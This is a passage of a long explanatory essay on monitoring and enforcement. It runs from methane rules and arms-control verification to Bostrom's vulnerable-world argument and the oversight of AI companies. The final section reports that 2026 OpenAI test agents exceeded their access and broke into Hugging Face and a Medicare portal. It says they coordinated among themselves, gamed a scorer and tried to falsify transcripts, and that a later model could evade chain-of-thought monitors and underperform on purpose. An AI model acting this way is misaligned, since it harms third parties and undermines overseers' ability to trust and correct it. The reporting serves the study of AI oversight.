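China offers a slightly better comparison, because the government is the same in both cases. China appears to have acted on CFC-11, but its coal mines make it the world's largest emitter of fossil fuel methane, and 19 of the 50 largest methane sources that UNEP has identified are Chinese coal sites. A state that can stop illegal factories therefore does not necessarily stop its methane, which fits the view that the rule matters. But mines differ from foam factories in cost and engineering, and UNEP only began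 sending alerts about coal in 2026, so China has had little time to respond.

A stronger test would follow the same companies before and after a binding rule took effect, and count repairs as well as replies. If an operator began to fix leaks in one country after it passed a law, but not in a neighbouring country without one, the operator's size, technology and habits could not explain the change. Brazil, Ghana and Kazakhstan were preparing stricter methane rules in 2026, which may soon provide some of that evidence. A global test is further off. Formal negotiations at the COP31 climate conference in November reached an impasse, while governments and companies made new voluntary promises on methane, according to Down To Earth's *Pulling the emergency brake on warming*.

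## Can better monitoring replace institutions, or the reverse?

Satellites have found far more methane leaks than anyone has repaired. Arms control better supports the view that good monitoring can work without institutions. For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles without inspectors or a common agency. They relied on "national technical means", a phrase that first appeared in their treaties in 1972, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

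### Satellites, locks and self-restraint

In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their missile launchers and bombers. The US Senate never ratified it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both sides broadly observed its terms until 1986. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how they checked each other using satellite pictures, intercepted signals and spies. Neither country needed the other's permission to photograph its missile fields by satellite, and no council could veto the pictures.

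The satellites took over observation, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had to negotiate the limits and promise not to hide their launchers from each other's satellites. From 1972 their agreements also set up joint commissions to discuss doubtful cases, according to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021). There were real violations to discuss, since the Soviet Union developed a forbidden missile and encrypted test data that it was supposed to share.

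Relying on national sensors also leaves most countries dependent on what other governments tell them. Few governments had spy satellites in 1979, and those that have them often keep the images secret. Egel and Vaynman point out that a government can share what it learns through a treaty without exposing its own intelligence sources. The American charge about Lop Nur would be easier to assess if its evidence had come from a treaty inspection.

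Automatic devices do more than satellites because they also respond to what they detect. A reactor's protection system pushes in the control rods when the power rises too fast, and many American nuclear weapons have locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming them. If such a device works, a response is almost certain, and a politician's hesitation cannot delay it. Researchers have proposed building similar limits into the chips that train AI models.

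Someone has to choose the limit that an automatic safeguard enforces, test the device and stop its owner from changing it. Chernobyl's operators had switched off some of their reactor's automatic protections before the accident, and Volkswagen's software turned down its cars' emission controls. Similarly, a lock on a bomb protects well against a thief but much less well against the government that built both.

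Other agreements have held with hardly any checking because their members didn't want to break them. Neither superpower had much to gain by breaking the unverified test ban of 1963, because both could still test underground. But an agreement that relies on self-interest can fail when a member's interests change, and it offers no way to reassure a member that begins to have doubts. The Biological Weapons Convention was just as lightly verified, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

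### How much can a state afford to show?

Inspectors could check what satellites can't see, but states often refuse to let them in. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Agreeing to stop an arms race would save both sides money, and inspections could in principle remove the fear of cheating. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

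The model has two states, a builder and a watcher. In each round, the watcher either takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers the builder a share of whatever they are disputing. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It can then spend money on secretly arming. If the attempt succeeds, the builder becomes permanently stronger and can demand better terms. If it fails, the watcher may still detect it, and is more likely to do so with inspectors on the ground.

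A deal saves both states the cost of arming or fighting, and the watcher can use this saving to reward the builder for its restraint. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a suitable reward can keep the builder from cheating if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects a failed attempt. S is the total saving from the deal, W is how much better off the builder would be if it armed successfully than if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward the builder can expect to lose, either because the watcher catches it or because it succeeds and its new weapons become known. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

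Suppose secret arming costs 1, has a 10 per cent chance of success and would bring a gain of 40, while the deal saves 7.5. The temptation to arm is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3, and the watcher has to detect at least a third of failed attempts to outweigh it, so satellites that detect 20 per cent would not be enough. If the gain were only 25, the temptation would fall to 1.5 and the watcher would need to detect only 11 per cent, so the same satellites would be enough. Coe and Vaynman use "closed deal" for an agreement that relies on outside observation and "open deal" for one that lets the watcher in.

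In the first example the states need an open deal, which must meet a second condition. The value the watcher could get by attacking an open builder, plus the value the builder could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming, must not exceed the total value at stake. Otherwise no division of that total can keep both states in the deal. For example, the total might be 100, with the builder able to get 32 by shutting the inspectors out and the watcher able to get 50 by attacking a builder that had never admitted inspectors. If inspections then raise the value of an attack by more than 18, the deal becomes impossible.

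| How much an attacker gains from each extra 10 points of detection | Highest detection rate that is safe for the builder | Can they reach the 33% they need? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 80% | Yes |
| 20 | 29% | No |

Monitoring that exposes cheating can also reveal information that the monitoring state could exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off. They prove that without it, some level of imperfect monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is the best theoretical argument for replacing institutions with monitoring, because the two states wouldn't need to trust each other. But where the trade-off exists, the monitoring state also has to promise not to exploit what it learns, and better monitoring makes that promise harder to believe.

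The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that each side knows the other's costs and chances of success. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain but would not change the main results.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq was hard to monitor from outside after 1991. Even after inspectors had found its secret nuclear programme, it hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Thorough inspections had to include the palaces where Saddam lived and the security service that had concealed the weapons work and also protected him from assassination.

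Saddam Hussein had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites where access might have posed such a danger. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

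The trade-off clearly influenced Saddam, but the American hints that sanctions would continue even after he disarmed may have too. Either problem could have prevented a deal.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". The naval treaties of Washington and London therefore needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so limits on air forces or armies would have needed inspectors. The Allies had shown in Germany after 1919 that such inspections could work.

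Britain didn't want inspectors at home. It had guaranteed France's security under the Treaty of Locarno, and they would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". The Americans feared that Japan would learn too much from inspections about their defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman compare similar Cold War negotiations that ended differently. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but the first SALT agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count missile silos. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished both sides' intermediate-range land-based missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of at night. In the early 1980s, American negotiators had demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until their government realised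 it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

The two sides avoided this problem by narrowing the inspections. The United States proposed continuous access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous if inspectors found it. The secrets had not changed much, but both governments now thought it safer to reveal some of them.

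These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes them important cases, but it doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Some governments also just want the weapons. A theory about the dangers of inspection can't easily explain why the nuclear powers kept testing for decades after seismology had removed most of the need for inspections.

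### Sensors that monitor and spy

Better technology could ease the trade-off or make it worse. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing. A sensor that works from outside a country's borders makes agreements easier because the monitoring state would use it with or without a treaty, so a treaty that relies on it exposes nothing new.

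Sensors inside a host country are harder for it to accept, because they may collect more than the treaty requires. The host needs what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning proof that the equipment records only what both sides agreed to. A camera with a fixed, low resolution might qualify. But to prove that the camera has no hidden abilities, the monitoring side may have to explain how it works, which could help the host deceive the monitors.

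Engineers have worked on ways to inspect nuclear warheads while keeping their designs secret. An information barrier withholds the sensitive part of a measurement and gives inspectors only what they need. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing anything about their design.

AI could make the problem worse. Software that searches an inspector's pictures for banned missiles could search the same pictures for gaps in a base's defences. Technology can also help a state hide its weapons, and then only more intrusive inspections will satisfy the other side. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* therefore concludes that states may refuse to sign some agreements because the monitoring would be so good.

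### Why some treaties verify lightly

Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, examines why some arms control agreements provide for intrusive inspections while others only ask members to report on themselves. She has collected about 225 agreements, the earliest from 1713. She argues that states sign agreements with intrusive inspections when they become less sure of one another, often because a new leader or political unrest makes the other country's future policy hard to predict.

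If two states expect each other to show restraint, they need no formal agreement. When something makes them less certain, they may hedge by signing one with light checks, such as an exchange of reports. If two states expect each other to cheat, they also sign nothing, because no deal seems worth the risk. A change of leadership on the other side can make cooperation worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring in case the old suspicions were right. Vaynman puts the INF Treaty among these intrusively monitored agreements, since neither Washington nor Moscow knew in 1987 whether the other had really changed.

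If she is right, the success of lightly verified treaties is weak evidence that verification is unnecessary. States choose light checks when they already have good reasons to expect compliance. The same checks wouldn't work as well where those reasons are missing.

### Rules that need less checking

A well-designed rule can also make up for weak monitoring. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, each bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry, so nobody had to look inside the aircraft to count them. This made the count less accurate, since a fleet of sixty bombers could carry several hundred weapons and still count as sixty warheads.

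A rule can also ban harmless things that look like dangerous ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have prohibited all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to distinguish civilian lorries from military ones, but every economy would have had to do without motor vehicles.

A limit and a complete ban both require some monitoring, but the choice between them affects how much. Under a complete ban, a single confirmed sighting proves a violation, as it nearly did with CFC-11. But a ban also makes cheating more valuable. One hidden warhead matters far more to a country whose rivals have none than to one that may openly keep a hundred, so Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of zero to need more monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

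### New START without inspectors

New START is a test of whether satellites can replace inspections, because the inspections stopped before the treaty ended. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. Each country could inspect the other's declared sites up to 18 times a year. Edward Ifft, a former American arms control official, writes in the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026) that they also sent each other about 2,000 notifications a year and exchanged a complete set of data every six months.

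| What a government wants to know | What satellites can show | What the treaty added |
|---|---|---|
| How many silos, submarines and bombers are there? | A good count | A declared list to compare it with |
| Where are the mobile launchers? | Those in their garrisons, but not always those on the move | Declared locations and notices of changes |
| How many warheads does a missile carry? | Very little | A declared number that inspectors could check |

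The last row matters most because a missile can carry several warheads, and technicians can add more inside a closed silo or submarine. If a country secretly overloads one missile in ten and inspectors check ten missiles at random each year, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88 per cent chance within two. Without inspectors or some other cooperation, a satellite has almost no chance of finding one.

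The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data, citing the war in Ukraine. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official and critic of the treaty, told The Washington Times (2026), "We just basically get nothing now." This was true of inspections and notifications, but American satellites could still count Russian silos, bombers and submarines. Ifft agrees that satellites do this well but says the ability to monitor warheads was deteriorating.

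In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Schneider (2026) objected that the offer included no verification. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but he did not take it up, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Trump wanted a new agreement that included China.

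From 2023 to early 2026, the two countries had agreed limits on warheads but no reliable way to check them. The limits expired in February. Satellites can still count launchers, but there is no longer an agreed number to compare the count with. Each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites has also expired. Ifft expects deployed warheads to increase. The United States had removed warheads from its missiles to stay within the limits and could now put them back, and Russia could load more onto its own missiles.

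Morić and Korda propose an agreement that would keep the old limits and replace inspectors with what they call cooperative technical means. Each side would open silo doors at set times so that the other could check by satellite whether they held missiles. Crews would paint codes on mobile launchers and bombers, and uncover the tops of some missiles so that the other side could count the warheads in satellite images. Analysts couldn't tell a real warhead from a decoy in these images, but they could work out the maximum number of real ones.

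This is probably the most practical proposal for doing without inspectors, and its proponents claim only that it would be easier to negotiate than a treaty with inspections. It would replace inspectors' visits, but Russia and the United States would still have to agree on limits, timetables and data exchanges, and someone would have to answer when a silo door was not opened as agreed.

There was little movement towards any such agreement by the end of November 2026. China denied reports of talks with the United States about mutual visits to nuclear sites. Before meeting Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen, Trump said he would propose inspections in all three countries as part of a deal to cut their arsenals, according to Fakti.bg. On 19 November the three leaders declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release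 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no talks on reductions. China says its arsenal is too small for such talks. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Treaties like these deal with a few governments and large, expensive weapons. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if mass destruction became cheap. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a future one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

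Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In what he calls the present "semi-anarchic default condition", states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no body can reliably make states cooperate, and among billions of people there are always a few who would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them.

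| Danger | Bostrom's example | What it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A few individuals can destroy a city | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from common materials | Preventive policing |
| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Weapons that make a first strike safe for the attacker | Global governance |
| Many people each do slight harm that adds up | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance |

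In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean monitoring people closely enough to stop almost any of them before they act. He uses "global governance" to mean a way to make states cooperate when it isn't in their separate interests. Neither can replace the other, because a world council couldn't stop someone from building a bomb at home, and monitoring every home wouldn't stop two governments from racing to strike first. If such bombs were easy to build and some governments refused to police their own people, both would be needed.

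Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers review what it flags and can send a response unit. Even this extreme form of monitoring depends on officials to interpret the evidence, decide what to do and act.

Officers relying on a monitoring system to prevent catastrophic attacks would have a very hard job. Suppose that 100 of the world's 8 billion people are planning such an attack in a given year, and that the system detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000. It would raise about 80,000 false alarms and 99 correct ones, so roughly one alarm in 800 would be right. If each detection is independent of the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that the system misses at least one attacker. Penalties would deter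 few of these people, so the officers would have to reach each one before the attack.

### The danger of tyranny

A government that could monitor everyone to find bomb-makers could use the same surveillance to find dissidents. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that past totalitarian states weakened partly because their leaders and citizens could see freer and richer countries abroad. A world government would remove that comparison, and better surveillance would help it crush opposition before it could organise. If such a regime could last indefinitely, it might count as a catastrophe.

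Bostrom accepts that surveillance and global governance could both serve a despot. His main reply is that the hypothesis is conditional. It describes what a civilisation would need to survive certain technologies, without implying that anyone should build the panopticon now or that the benefits would outweigh the dangers. But if the alternative really were the loss of many cities, he thinks people might reasonably accept intrusions they would otherwise reject.

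He also suggests that software could blur faces and bodies and reveal an identity only when an investigation required it, while other people and programs monitored the officers. These measures would make casual abuse harder, but they would do little to protect against a government that controls both the officers and the people who check them. Courts, legislators or rival states could stop such a government only if they had the power to refuse its orders. But a surveillance system strong enough to prevent every attack could also help the government remove them.

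Monitoring a scarce ingredient instead of the whole population reduces this danger. Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and DNA companies check orders for dangerous sequences, so they don't need to watch most people. This works only while a weapon needs something that few people can make or buy. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone starts from a hypothetical bomb that needs no such ingredient, and nobody knows whether such a bomb is possible.

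## How are AI companies monitored, and who acts on the findings?

Guarding against Bostrom's imagined bomb would require watching everyone, but so far only a few companies can build the most capable AI models. Most monitoring takes place inside those companies, which own the computers, keep the records and employ the people who read them.

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing a large number of AI agents, which are AI models that work through tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. During the tests, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Two reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers, describe what the monitoring detected and how people responded. The outside report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*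 (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### Tests, logs and written reasoning

A capability test gives a model tasks and counts how many it completes. The agents in July were taking one called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what protections a model needs before release. It ran the test in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, because the test shows little about a model's ability to attack software if the model refuses to try.

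The newest models can be too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR said that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a test has only five tasks longer than that and a model completes three, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. More long tasks would narrow the range, but timing one person on one such task takes at least two working days.

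Models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's engine software did. METR found that in July agents used the published paper on ExploitGym to predict how the automatic scorer would judge them. Much of what they did next was aimed at satisfying that scorer without doing the task.

Logs record what an agent does, including its commands, messages and network connections. Security software searches them for unusual patterns and alerts staff. A second model monitors the agent's chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they act. It checks for signs of cheating or sabotage, which may appear in the notes before any harmful action. OpenAI had used such monitors mainly on agents that wrote code for its own staff, and much less on research runs like the one in July.

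### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report gives the dates on which its staff or software noticed something wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a shared message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not know how significant the message board was |
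| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the service offline, tightened access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | They stopped the tests and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

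The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the June alert and six days after the one on 5 July. Staff could have stopped the run in far less time, so the time condition failed because of the decision rather than the detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

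In June, OpenAI's responders correctly traced the activity to a cyber test, but they treated that origin as a reason to let it continue. Their decision is easier to understand given that agents in a cyber test are told to attack software, so most alarms from one are presumably harmless.

It took both Hugging Face and OpenAI to establish who had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July as the work of an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.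 Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

### What the logs could prove

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Many of them had tasks that mistakes in the test had made impossible. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway and divided the work among themselves.

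The two reports differ on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they had already found a way to produce the right answers and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent this behavior, while removing impossible tasks would address the problem under either explanation.

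The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them, although OpenAI had never built that check. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The entries were all small experiments and were easy to spot. METR found no agent that had successfully rewritten its history, but could not rule that out.

Even at seven per cent, the problem is serious because testers rely on an AI test's log as inspectors rely on the seal on a plutonium store, to show whether anyone tampered with it while they weren't watching. If an agent can alter the log, testers need a second record that the agent can't reach.

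The investigators also had far more text than people could read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. The main attacker was a different, unreleased model. OpenAI had restricted access to it, and METR could not question it.

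An accident during a test is also imperfect evidence about the products customers use. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to break into surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. That is reassuring about customer use, but the danger in July came from research runs without those protections.

### When a model writes less down

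OpenAI is extending its reasoning monitors to every run in which a model has access to tools. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the attack looked like.

A week after that report, OpenAI released a model that is harder for such monitors to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to Gizmodo, the company's technical documentation says that telling Astra about a monitor can make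 it shorten its notes disproportionately.

According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, who works on the problem at OpenAI, wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". A log records the commands an agent gives, but the agent's notes can show what those commands are for.

OpenAI also had reasons to think Astra was safer. The evasion appeared mostly in tests where the model was told to evade, and OpenAI found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

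That last result is harder to interpret if the flags depend partly on the model's notes. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80 per cent of cases in the first and 40 per cent in the second. The second model gets half as many flags although it behaves no better. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra's behaviour improved, including tests of whether it stays within its permissions, so missed cases are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lower number of flags. But a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model's notes are harder to read.

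OpenAI decided that the improvement outweighed the loss and released the model. American law did not require it to get anyone else's agreement.

### Eighty-three days to an email

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test, and the portal had blocked it from some of the information. Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed.

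Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using emails and text messages that the government released in November. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at its address for tips from the public. Staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, began checking it on the Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

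OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it, 83 in all. (The usual figure of 84 counts from 18 June in Universal Time to the Australian date of the email.) OpenAI told the government that it had needed the time between August and September for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but Services Australia confirmed the flaw within two working days of starting to check. Until the agency knew about the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it.

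The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the agent reached only aggregate statistics and internal files. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, nevertheless set up a taskforce to consider new laws and whether to involve the police. He also wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

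Other companies have had similar failures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic disclosed the first three cases together in July and the fourth in September.

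| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned | When authorities learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission during training | By 26 May | About 26 May | August | Unclear |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September, from the Australian government | 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | By 16 July, from Hugging Face |
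| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Unclear | 30 July | Unclear |

These are only the incidents that somebody found and made public. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

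### Who can make a company stop?

An AI company can stop its own agents faster than anyone else. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym throughout the company, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI announced that in August it also paused many runs involving Astra until they met stricter security requirements. The company lost research time during these pauses while its competitors kept working.

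OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert.

A rule that interrupts a run when staff can't dismiss a severe alert within half an hour is only useful if the company follows it even when the alerts are false. Suppose OpenAI starts 30,000 runs and its monitors wrongly raise a severe alert on one in a thousand. Staff then have to investigate 30 false alerts, and each one they can't dismiss in time interrupts an experiment. After a few months without a real incident, researchers will have good arguments for raising the alert threshold or allowing more time. The board's safety committee can refuse these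 changes, but it is part of the same organisation.

Several public bodies have powers that don't depend on the company's consent.

| Body | Main powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Since August 2026 it can demand documents, test general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The rules exclude research prototypes that are not yet on the market |
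| US Federal Trade Commission | It can demand records and act against unfair or deceptive business practices | It has no detailed safety rules for AI models to enforce |
| California | Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | The definition of an incident is narrow |
| New York | Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours | The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

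The European Union has the strongest of these powers, but the July attack shows how a company's research can fall outside them. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the Commission could at least ask about its role because OpenAI offers that model to customers. Rules that begin when a product is released are poorly suited to agents that can do harm before then.

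California's law covers research more directly but defines incidents mostly by their results. For example, developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might meet the second description, but the Medicare break-in probably meets neither. If it had met either, a 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, but the report would have gone to an office in California. Australia, in a similar position to Sweden after Chernobyl, would have needed its own rule. Its government has since signalled national standards that may require AI companies to report accidental hacking.

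Illinois has also passed AI laws, so a company may have to meet several states' requirements at once. Large companies usually prefer one national standard, but Congress has not set one for these incidents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Its general powers let it treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that announces safety controls and doesn't operate them could face a case even though no law required the controls. The FTC would still need the company's logs to prove what happened inside the company.

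The penalties these bodies impose give developers a reason to spend more on containing agents and to stop doubtful runs sooner. None of these bodies can deter the agents themselves, which have no money or licence to lose.

### The White House accord

The American government has mostly asked companies to cooperate. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary government review of advanced models before release (Fortune, 2026). An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review, and the signed version allows 30 days, after industry objections, according to PPC Land. Trump had postponed signing in May because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China.

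On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most advanced ones, is supposed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from getting into other systems.
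- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

Judged against the six steps from a rule to a response, this design is fairly complete. It provides for observation, people to interpret the results and a body with authority to decide. But every part except the auditor is inside the company, and the company chooses the auditor. The accord creates no new legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

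At first the accord had no deadlines. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some, according to CNA.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls |
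| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. This order could help if the auditors influence the standards, but it could also let each company write standards that it already meets. None of the announced deadlines is for completing or publishing an audit.

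The main arguments for voluntary commitments are that companies can act quickly and know their own systems. The companies agreed on deadlines about two months after signing, while New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Engineers who run the models know which controls are practical, and they can change a standard within weeks when a new kind of failure appears. OpenAI's pauses show that companies sometimes stop valuable work without an order. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, so the accord could serve as a trial.

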